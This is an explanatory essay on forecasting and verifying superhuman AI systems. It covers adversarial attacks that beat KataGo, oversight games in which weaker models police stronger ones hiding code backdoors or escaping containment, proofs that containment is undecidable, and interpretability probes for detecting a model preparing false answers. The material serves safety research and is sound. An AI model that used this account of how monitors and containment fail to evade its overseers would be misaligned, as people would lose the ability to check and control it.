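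The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At that setting, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program and 95.7% of 1,052 against the patched one. Even at 10 million visits,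 which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 36 games out of 50.

The adversary is not a strong Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Under the Elo formula, a 97.3% score against KataGo puts the adversary about 620 points above it, so amateurs who regularly beat the adversary would have to be rated higher still. But KataGo easily beats professionals, who easily beat amateurs. A single rating per player can't represent this circle, so the forecast from an 800-point gap is reliable only if no such circle exists.

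One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method by studying records of its games, and could then use it without help from a computer during play. Wang and colleagues report that he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before a machine found it.

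KataGo's own forecasts of the result were also wrong. For most of a typical losing game, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the ring was captured. Anyone who relied on a superhuman program to judge who was winning would have been badly misled.

The rule about surprising moves fails here too. There is no deep reason when KataGo lets an enormous group be surrounded, but an onlooker who trusts it and follows the rule would assume there is one. In the queen sacrifice example, the 83% depended on the player's belief that Deep Blue would play a losing sacrifice only 1% of the time. If the true figure in that kind of position were 10%, the probability that the sacrifice wins would be about 32%. To interpret a strange move correctly, the observer needs to know how often the system blunders in that kind of position, and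 the system's overall strength may be a poor guide to its blunder rate there.

### Retraining did not remove the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers set a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a retrained network searching just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

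Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was longer training on the problem positions, which later KataGo networks had received. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for a way to beat a version of KataGo and the defender then learned to stop it. The third was a new Go program built around a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional design that KataGo and similar programs use. New attackers beat all three at least some of the time.

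| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Adapted ring | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
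| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker's ring | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker's ring | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker's ring | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer program | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The "gift" attack exploits a new kind of blunder. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves.

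Defending against a known, unchanging attack took little computation, and the defences usually made new attacks harder to find or less reliable, especially when the program searched more. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But humans see only subtle differences between one ring attack and the next and can defend against all of them about equally well, while the programs had to learn each variation more or less separately.

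These results describe KataGo up to May 2024. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for weaknesses of this kind with less computation. It searches directly for situations that a game-playing agent handles badly, without training an opponent against the agent. MADRID works with agents of any design, so an evaluator could use it on systems very different from KataGo.

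### When "it will win" is a safe forecast

KataGo failed to meet one condition for confidence in a result, that the system's competence holds in the domain. It had demonstrated its competence against copies of itself, other programs and human experts, none of whom steered the game towards giant rings. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Here the opponent alone produced the shift, since the rules and the board stayed the same. The forecast that KataGo would win was excellent for nearly every game anyone played against it before 2022, but very poor for games against an opponent trained to exploit it.

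Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should have been easy to achieve in Go, because the programs are so strong and an opponent can do little except place stones, and that it will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Another reason for caution about extending the result to a superintelligence is that KataGo's weights do not change between games, so it can lose to the same trick indefinitely, whereas a human novice can learn the defence from an explanation. A system that could understand such an explanation, or work one out after its first defeat, might lose once and then recover. It is unclear whether it would do so reliably, and even one defeat could do serious harm if the system is running something important.

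Anyone who relies on such a system must allow for sudden failure at a task it normally performs far better than any human. Someone who hopes to stop a hostile system might look for a similar weakness, but may lack the advantages the researchers had. They could play against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it did not learn from its defeats. They also had enough computing power to train the ring adversary, which took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor.

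## Strategies people would not recognise in advance

Before 2022, someone listing ways to beat the Go program KataGo would probably have left out the giant ring of stones. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes the general problem. A system is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if the predictor cannot list all its options there, so it may do something she never considered. In the weak form, she has overlooked an option but would see its merit if someone showed it to her. In the strong form, she would not expect the plan to work even if she saw all of it beforehand, because it depends on facts she doesn't know.

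Arbital's example of the strong form is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to people of the eleventh century. They understand the problem of a hot house and have sensible ideas of their own, such as running cool river water over nearby surfaces. But they don't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, so they have no reason to expect the machine in the sketch to cool a house. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the gas lose that heat outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to cool the room.

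The entry *strong uncontainability*, on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the definition more exact. Let *d* be the full description of a strategy, *K* what the predictor knows and *F* the background facts she lacks. The system is strongly uncontainable if it has strategies for which

*P*(*d* works | *K*) is low, but *P*(*d* works | *K* and *F*) is high.

This affects forecasts of ability more than forecasts of results. An eleventh-century householder could reasonably predict that a skilled builder who wanted her house cool would make it cooler, but her estimate of how cool anyone could ever make it would be wrong. Arbital notes that the strong form makes it hard to put a low upper limit on how successful a system could be, which is a problem for anyone who wants to show that a system could not do a particular kind of harm.

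### Surprise without greater intelligence

Vinge's Principle implies that a system that outperforms people in a rich domain will be uncontainable there, at least in the weak sense. But a system can also be uncontainable without being smarter overall, if it searches possibilities that people find hard to search. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. The adversary that found the ring attack also fits, since human amateurs can beat it at Go.

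A system doesn't need to be more intelligent than people to find strategies they wouldn't recognise in advance. The engineers who developed air conditioning were presumably born no cleverer than people of the tenth century, but they had inherited several hundred years of other people's discoveries. An AI system could gain a similar advantage by reading more than any person can, or by running experiments whose results its designers haven't seen. An evaluator therefore can't rule out such strategies just because a system scores below human experts on general tests.

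In a narrow domain such as noughts and crosses, a far more capable system may have no surprising options. Arbital's entry on advanced agents gives another case, problems with a single solution that is too hard to compute and no partial successes on the way to it. Guessing a long random password is an example, because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. A superintelligence that could only guess might therefore do no better than a person with a computer.

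These limits hold only while the system stays inside the narrow domain. A system that could talk to the password's owner might persuade him to reveal it.

### How much is left to discover

People disagree about how often the strong form will occur. One argument for expecting it is that people only partly know the rules of many important domains. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of human psychology, which is very complicated and much of which is unexplored. The ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising, so there are probably more.

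History gives another reason to expect strategies that people would not recognise in advance. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen twentieth-century methods, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know the true and complete laws of nature.

One counterargument is that people know some domains very well. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules. However clever a system is, it should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

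The absence of visible alien civilisations, known as the Fermi paradox, is also weak evidence against faster-than-light travel and other powers that would make an advanced civilisation conspicuous. If faster-than-light travel were possible, civilisations from a much larger region of space could have reached Earth by now, and it would be even harder to explain why none has.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks when applied to basic physics. People in the tenth century had no precisely tested physical laws, so their failure to foresee air conditioning is poor evidence that well-tested laws will turn out to be wrong. But a new strategy seldom needs a new law of physics. A chemist who concluded from the rules of chemistry that nobody could make gold from lead by any means would have been mistaken, because physicists can already turn one element into another with nuclear reactions.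 The absence of aliens is also irrelevant to many of the strategies that worry people, since a new way of manipulating voters or breaking into computers would leave no trace a telescope could detect. Strong uncontainability therefore seems much more likely in psychology, biology and computer security than in fundamental physics.

The entry leaves open how much people could reduce the problem by confining a system to an isolated computer with very limited ways of communicating. It also leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a barrier, under the best conditions, is closer to 20% or 80%.

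### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Someone who can't foresee a strategy may still be able to judge it once she sees it. An eleventh-century householder shown a sketch of an air conditioner could not tell what it would do, but she could notice that it cooled a room and, with enough patient teaching, learn why it works. *Strong uncontainability* raises the possibility that some of a superintelligence's strategies could not be explained to humans even with such teaching, just as an air conditioner can't be explained to a chimpanzee.

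The experiment with four grandmasters, who tried to find AlphaZero's moves, tested how much people can learn from a superhuman system afterwards. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first had to find ideas that the program used and people didn't. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and its search compares possible continuations. The researchers looked for weighted combinations of as few of these numbers as possible that distinguished the continuation AlphaZero preferred from ones it rejected. They treated each combination as a candidate concept.

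The researchers then checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They used a version that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required that a concept be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

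Each grandmaster worked on three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles for each. Between the two rounds of puzzles, the researchers showed them only AlphaZero's preferred continuations and never named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
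| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general instead of learning the particular concepts. The experiment had no comparison group that studied other strange moves, which would have helped to settle this. The grandmasters also saw only concepts that another program had learned, so their improvement is not evidence about the candidate concepts that the researchers discarded.

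In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a good central square straight away. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was the pawn's advance, which weakened Black's king. This made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, and without the pawn move White would have been lost.

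This is milder than the air conditioner case, because the grandmasters knew all the rules of chess and were unaware only of some of their consequences. They could follow AlphaZero's reasoning once they saw the moves that came next. But some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the new puzzles after their lesson.

Other systems may be harder to learn from. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a grandmaster-level chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

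### A counterexample that took 87 years to find

Mathematics has a much clearer example of a result that was hard to find and easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using a polynomial to calculate each entry. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, different inputs that are close enough together always give different outputs. The conjecture was that different inputs would then give different outputs however far apart they were, so the map could always be reversed.

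The problem had been open for 87 years, according to Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reported. The map is

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* ).

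A short calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), and anyone who can do arithmetic with fractions can check this in a few minutes.

Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician's blog What's new, explains why a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The determinant of such a map could contain more than a thousand terms that all have to cancel, but a polynomial of the relevant size has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

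People worked out afterwards why the map exists. A cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. Multiplying each pair back together gives the same cubic, so multiplication takes three different inputs to one output. The counterexample is a disguised version of this multiplication. Tao wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step of the disguise, but he could verify every step, which was enough to be certain that the conjecture was false.

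People could verify the counterexample without trusting Fable or Alpöge. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map independently with the proof assistant Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. When Aragon told an AI system that someone had found a counterexample, it replied that the conjecture was a famous open problem and that people constantly claim to have solved such problems. That was a reasonable guess because the system had only heard about the result, but anyone with the map could check the arithmetic instead of guessing.

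### How far checking reaches

The counterexample was easy to check because mathematicians had agreed long before on exactly what would count as one. Few real plans can be checked this way. Someone can confirm that an air conditioner cools a room and still miss what else it does. Engineers used chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants for decades before chemists realised in the 1970s that these gases damage the ozone layer. Carrying out a plan is also a useless test if failure would be irreversible.

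Checking is even harder when the system that produced the work is trying to mislead the checker. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a weaker AI system would successfully oversee a stronger one under these conditions. Language models played four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", faced an opponent, the "Houdini". The last column of the table gives the overseer's modelled success rate against an opponent 400 Elo points stronger in general ability.

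| Game | What the overseer has to do | Modelled success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system contained in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while an overseer guessing at random would almost never win the other games.

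The figures come from a model fitted to the results of the games. Each AI system has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. It also has two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The Elo formula converts the gap between the overseer's rating and its opponent's into the overseer's chance of winning.

Engels and colleagues assume that a game rating stays flat until a system is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. They used only the rising part for the forecasts in the table.

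They also let the overseer build up to its opponent in stages. A trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker for an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The table shows the results for the best number of stages in each game.

Extra stages of oversight help only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose that both sides gain one game point for each point of general ability, and that the overseer has an even chance against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability. If a system halfway between them acts as an intermediate checker, each stage succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time, compared with 50% for direct oversight. If the opponent's 400-point lead instead carries over fully into the game, the overseer would win 9% of the time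 directly but only 6% with the intermediate checker, because each of the two stages would succeed only 24% of the time.

The model treats the stages as independent, although an error in one could make an error in the next more likely. The general ratings of the systems tested covered a range of only 274 points, so the results for a gap of 400 points are an extrapolation. All the players were AI models from early 2025 or before, and the opponents followed instructions to play a hostile role. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people would succeed in overseeing a superintelligence, though the model predicts that success generally becomes less likely as the gap grows.

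More capable opponents did not always get better at deceiving the overseer. In the code game, they produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than a weaker model's. In the debates, judges improved with general ability, but debaters did not get better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues suggest looking for forms of oversight like these, in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the system it is checking.

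## What can be proved from a system's design

An overseer who can't judge a system's plans one by one might try to judge the system itself before it acts. Nobody has a full description of a person's mind, but the developers of a program have its complete text, and the developers of a neural network have every weight. This description and the inputs together determine what the system will do, so it seems that a clever enough inspector could predict its behaviour without ever watching it run.

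### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no method of inspection can determine for every program, given its text and input, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This simple question is called the halting problem.

Suppose somebody had a method, Forecast, that always finishes and always answers this question correctly. A programmer could then write a short program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program *P* and works as follows:

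1. It runs Forecast to find out whether *P* stops when *P* receives its own text as input.
2. If the answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.

No method can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a method, Forecast, existed, one could write a program, Contrary, that reads a program's text, uses Forecast to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if Forecast predicts that it will stop, and stops if Forecast predicts that it will run forever, so Forecast is wrong either way. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. Keeping the forecast secret wouldn't help, because Contrary contains its own copy of Forecast.

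Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, nobody can write a checker that determines, for every program, whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

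### Harm as a halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply these results to a superintelligence in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They describe the superintelligence as a program that takes the state of the world as input, acts on the world according to its output, and can simulate any other program. Containing it would require a control strategy that blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would need a test that determines whether running any given program on any given input would harm humans.

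The proof that no test can always determine whether a program is harmful uses a program called HaltHarm. Given any program *T* and input *I*, HaltHarm first runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world so that this part harms nobody. If *T* stops, HaltHarm then runs a routine that harms people. A test that could always determine whether HaltHarm is harmful could therefore determine whether any program stops on a given input, which Turing proved impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is impossible in principle.

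### What the theorems leave open

The proof is sound, but it does not fully support the conclusion about superintelligence. It rules out a single test that works for all programs, whereas a regulator has to judge only a particular program. Many programs are easy to judge, and engineers have proved important facts about some of the harder ones. For example, they proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires.

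Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence that helps with epidemics or poverty, they argue, would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole world as its input. This is a good reason to expect verification to be very hard, but it doesn't prove that verification is impossible, because seL4 was verified even though it is written in a general programming language, in which one can also write programs that nobody can verify.

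Busy beavers illustrate both how hard it is to prove what a program will do and how such proofs can succeed in particular cases. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all the programs of its size for a very simple kind of computer. About 40 programs with only five internal states had resisted every attempt to prove that they never stop, until an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. No method can settle the cases for every size.

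An inspector can also avoid the theorem by running only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to this policy, because she doesn't promise to run every harmless program. She will refuse some harmless programs, and she will refuse every useful superintelligence if nobody can prove any of them harmless.

The theorems also don't depend on intelligence. Contrary is only a few lines long and isn't intelligent. Vinge's Principle no longer applies once the predictor is as capable as the system, but no predictor, however capable, can solve the halting problem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no level of intelligence will let a machine break the laws of physics or compute what an ordinary computer could not compute in unlimited time.

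Fox also disputes the use of Rice's theorem. He builds a separate mathematical theory for traits of machines, such as being moral or contained, and finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a method exists for detecting such a trait. A method may therefore be possible, but Fox does not provide one. He adds that certainty would require a formal proof, and that people would first have to state what they want precisely enough for a machine to interpret it. HaltHarm avoids this difficulty by assuming that its routine is harmful, whereas a real inspector would have to define harm.

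### Irreducible in detail, predictable in outline

An inspector who has a program's inputs can always find out what it does in its first million steps by running a copy for that long, but she learns this from watching the copy rather than from the design. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its exact state after a million steps is to work through all of them. He suggested that such processes are why complex systems are so hard to understand.

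Wolfram studied rows of cells that are each black or white. At every step, a cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether they could predict such rows in outline. They grouped the cells into blocks of *n*, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that governs the blocks directly. If *f* is the original rule, *g* the rule for blocks and *C* the step of turning cells into blocks, they needed

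*C*(*f* ⁿᵗ(*a*)) = *g* ᵗ(*C*(*a*))

for every starting row *a* and every number of steps *t*. In words, running the original row for *n* × *t* steps and then blurring it must give the same answer as blurring it first and running the simpler rule for *t* steps.

Researchers found a suitable grouping of cells for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours were black too. A solid black stretch therefore loses one block from each end at every block step. This makes it possible to predict, without calculating any individual cells, that a stretch of 21 black blocks with white around it will be gone after 11 block steps, or 33 steps of the original rule.

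Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, however. Of the 256 rules, only rule 110, which can carry out any computation, has such a proof. The simple forecast that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is almost trivial, because it only rules out the pattern white-black-white-black-white after the start. They also describe a more useful case, in which every cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but the digits alone are easy to predict.

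Irreducibility doesn't make every fact about a system unpredictable, but the fact an inspector cares about may not be one of the predictable ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld found their groupings by trying many possibilities, and they failed to find any for 16 rules, perhaps only because they ran out of computing power.

### Approving a successor without knowing its acts

A capable AI system may face the inspector's problem itself if it designs a more capable successor or rewrites its own code. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a thinking system without being able to predict its exact outputs. Deep Blue's programmers reasoned this way when they decided to run it. They knew how it searched through possible games, so they were confident that it would try to win and would reason effectively about how to do so.

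Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, contrast a military drone with an AI general. Existing methods could verify that the drone follows certain rules of engagement. A general running a whole war has far more freedom and will come up with strategies nobody expected, so an inspector couldn't check its possible decisions one at a time.

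She needs a statement that covers decisions she cannot list. The baker doesn't know which deductions his accountant will claim, but if he knows that she never claims anything without a receipt, he can conclude that whatever she claims will have one. For a successor system, the statement has the form

for every action *a*: if the successor takes *a*, then *a* satisfies the condition.

The successor's actions appear only as the variable *a* in a "for every" statement. If the parent system had to replace *a* with the actual actions, it would need to know them in advance, and by Vinge's Principle the successor would then be no more capable than the parent.

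Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a design that seems well suited to proofs about its behaviour. A clever but untrusted part, the suggester, proposes an action along with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as some safe default, such as doing nothing. A simple checker then checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the system takes the action; otherwise it takes the default. People could approve this system without understanding the suggester, as long as they believe that anything provable under the checker's rules is true.

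### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The difficulty appears when a system of this kind tries to approve a successor built the same way. Let *T* be the rules of proof that both use. The parent has to reason as follows:

1. The successor departs from its default only when it has a proof in *T* that an action is good enough.
2. So for any such action, *T* proves that the action is good enough.
3. Whatever *T* proves is true.
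4. So whatever the successor does will be good enough.

The parent can establish the first two steps by reading the successor's code. The third is the problem, because the parent's own reasoning takes place in *T*, so *T* would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows what happens if it does. Let φ be any claim, and suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Then *T* proves φ itself, whatever φ is. The proof is short:

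1. Construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ".
2. If *T* proves ψ, then *T* also proves that it proves ψ. Putting these together, *T* proves φ.
3. *T* is strong enough to reproduce step 2, so *T* proves "if *T* proves ψ, then *T* proves φ".
4. Combining this with the original supposition, *T* proves "if *T* proves ψ, then φ".
5. That is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

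If *T* proved that every claim it can prove is true, it would therefore prove every claim, including the claim that the most dangerous action available is safe. If *T* doesn't prove this, the parent can't approve the successor, even when the successor is an exact copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

The same problem arises for knowledge and belief as for proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory and computer science rely on, become inconsistent once they allow sentences like ψ. It offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

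Fallenstein and Soares describe what they call the procrastination paradox, an example of what goes wrong when a system trusts its future self too readily. The system's only goal is for somebody to press a certain button at some time. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system never presses the button. A solution to the Löbian obstacle has to give a system enough trust in its successors to build them, but not so much that it leaves everything to them.

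### Partial solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest solution gives each successor slightly weaker rules of proof. Let *T*₀ be ordinary set theory, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. A system that reasons in *T*₇ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₆, because *T*₇ assumes that whatever *T*₆ proves is true. But after seven rewrites the system reasons in *T*₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

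Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising, endless sequence of sets of rules. Each set can be used to prove that the next is reliable, but only for claims whose individual cases a computer could in principle check, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". Many safety conditions have this form, but a guarantee that something will eventually happen, such as the button being pressed, does not.

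Another approach, model polymorphism, lets a system trust later copies of itself about future decisions but not about the present one. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a research workshop, reports that this avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a version in proof-checking software, but they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of "large cardinals", infinite sets so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. The system's trust therefore depends on stronger assumptions that people must accept without proof.

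Some simple tasks still cause problems for most of the designs in the workshop summary. Suppose a system proves a difficult statement and writes the statement in a notebook because its memory is full. A week later it reads the note and infers that it must have proved the statement. Under these designs, it cannot conclude that the statement is true, because that would again require *T* to prove that whatever *T* proves is true.

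Real systems are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where much of this work took place, concedes in *New report* (2015). Later research has therefore moved towards probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a procedure that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) still described the results on trusting successors as limited to narrow kinds of agent, such as those that aim only for a result that is good enough.

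In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport start from the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents, which choose the action with the best expected result, would see no advantage in modifying themselves. Their most realistic version assumes that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the principle they wanted to respect.

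*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing full certification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be enough if people can inspect the successor again when the period ends, but it is not enough if the successor could do irreversible harm before then.

The Löbian obstacle prevents a system from certifying others that reason with rules as strong as its own. It is less of a problem for a human inspector, because she can approve a simple checker whose rules are weaker than the mathematics she already accepts. Her main difficulty is that the systems she has to inspect are not designed around such a checker.

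### What anyone can read from a trained network

A neural network's weights describe it completely, but they contain no explicit statement of its aim. The number of possible inputs makes the network hard to analyse. If a language model uses 50,000 different pieces of text, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 pieces, so nobody can check them individually. The halting problem is not the main obstacle, because a typical language model carries out a fixed number of calculations to choose each word or piece of a word, so each choice always finishes.

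A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose a unit in a network computes 2*x* − 3*y* + 1, where *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output then lies between 1 and 2 for every input in those ranges. An inspector can calculate such limits layer by layer and sometimes prove that no small change to an image will change the network's answer. But the limits tend to get looser at each layer. If two units both output the same number between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but this method shows only that it lies between −1 and 1. After many layers the limits may be too wide to be useful.

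Interpretability research tries to find out what the numbers inside a network represent. A common tool is the probe, a weighted sum of these numbers that separates inputs with some feature from inputs without it. Researchers find this sum by recording the numbers for many inputs of each kind. They can then change the numbers and see whether the output changes as expected, which is evidence that the network uses the feature and doesn't merely carry information about it. The candidate concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero were weighted sums of this kind.

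Probing a network's internal representations can help predict a system's actions and aims. If a probe reliably detected that a model was preparing a false answer, an evaluator could predict the falsehood before the model wrote it. However, researchers need examples of a feature to train a probe for it, so they can build probes only for features they can already recognise. That makes probes a poor defence against strategies nobody has thought of. Failing to find a feature is also weak evidence that it is absent, because the network may represent it in a form the probe can't detect.

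Even a perfect reading of a system's internal state would not be enough to predict results, because the system's own forecast may be wrong. KataGo's forecast was wrong in the games it lost to the ring attack.

Proposals for provably safe AI generally call for a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of the harm to avoid, and a proof that, in that model, the system's actions will avoid the harm or keep its probability below some limit. AI systems can now prove some very hard theorems, and a small program can check a formal proof, so people don't have to trust its author. Finding the proof may therefore no longer be the hardest part. People would still have to define harm and supply a model of the world that stays accurate when a very capable system acts in it. The proof applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. For example, if the system could use a fact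 about human psychology that the model omits, the proof would not cover the result.

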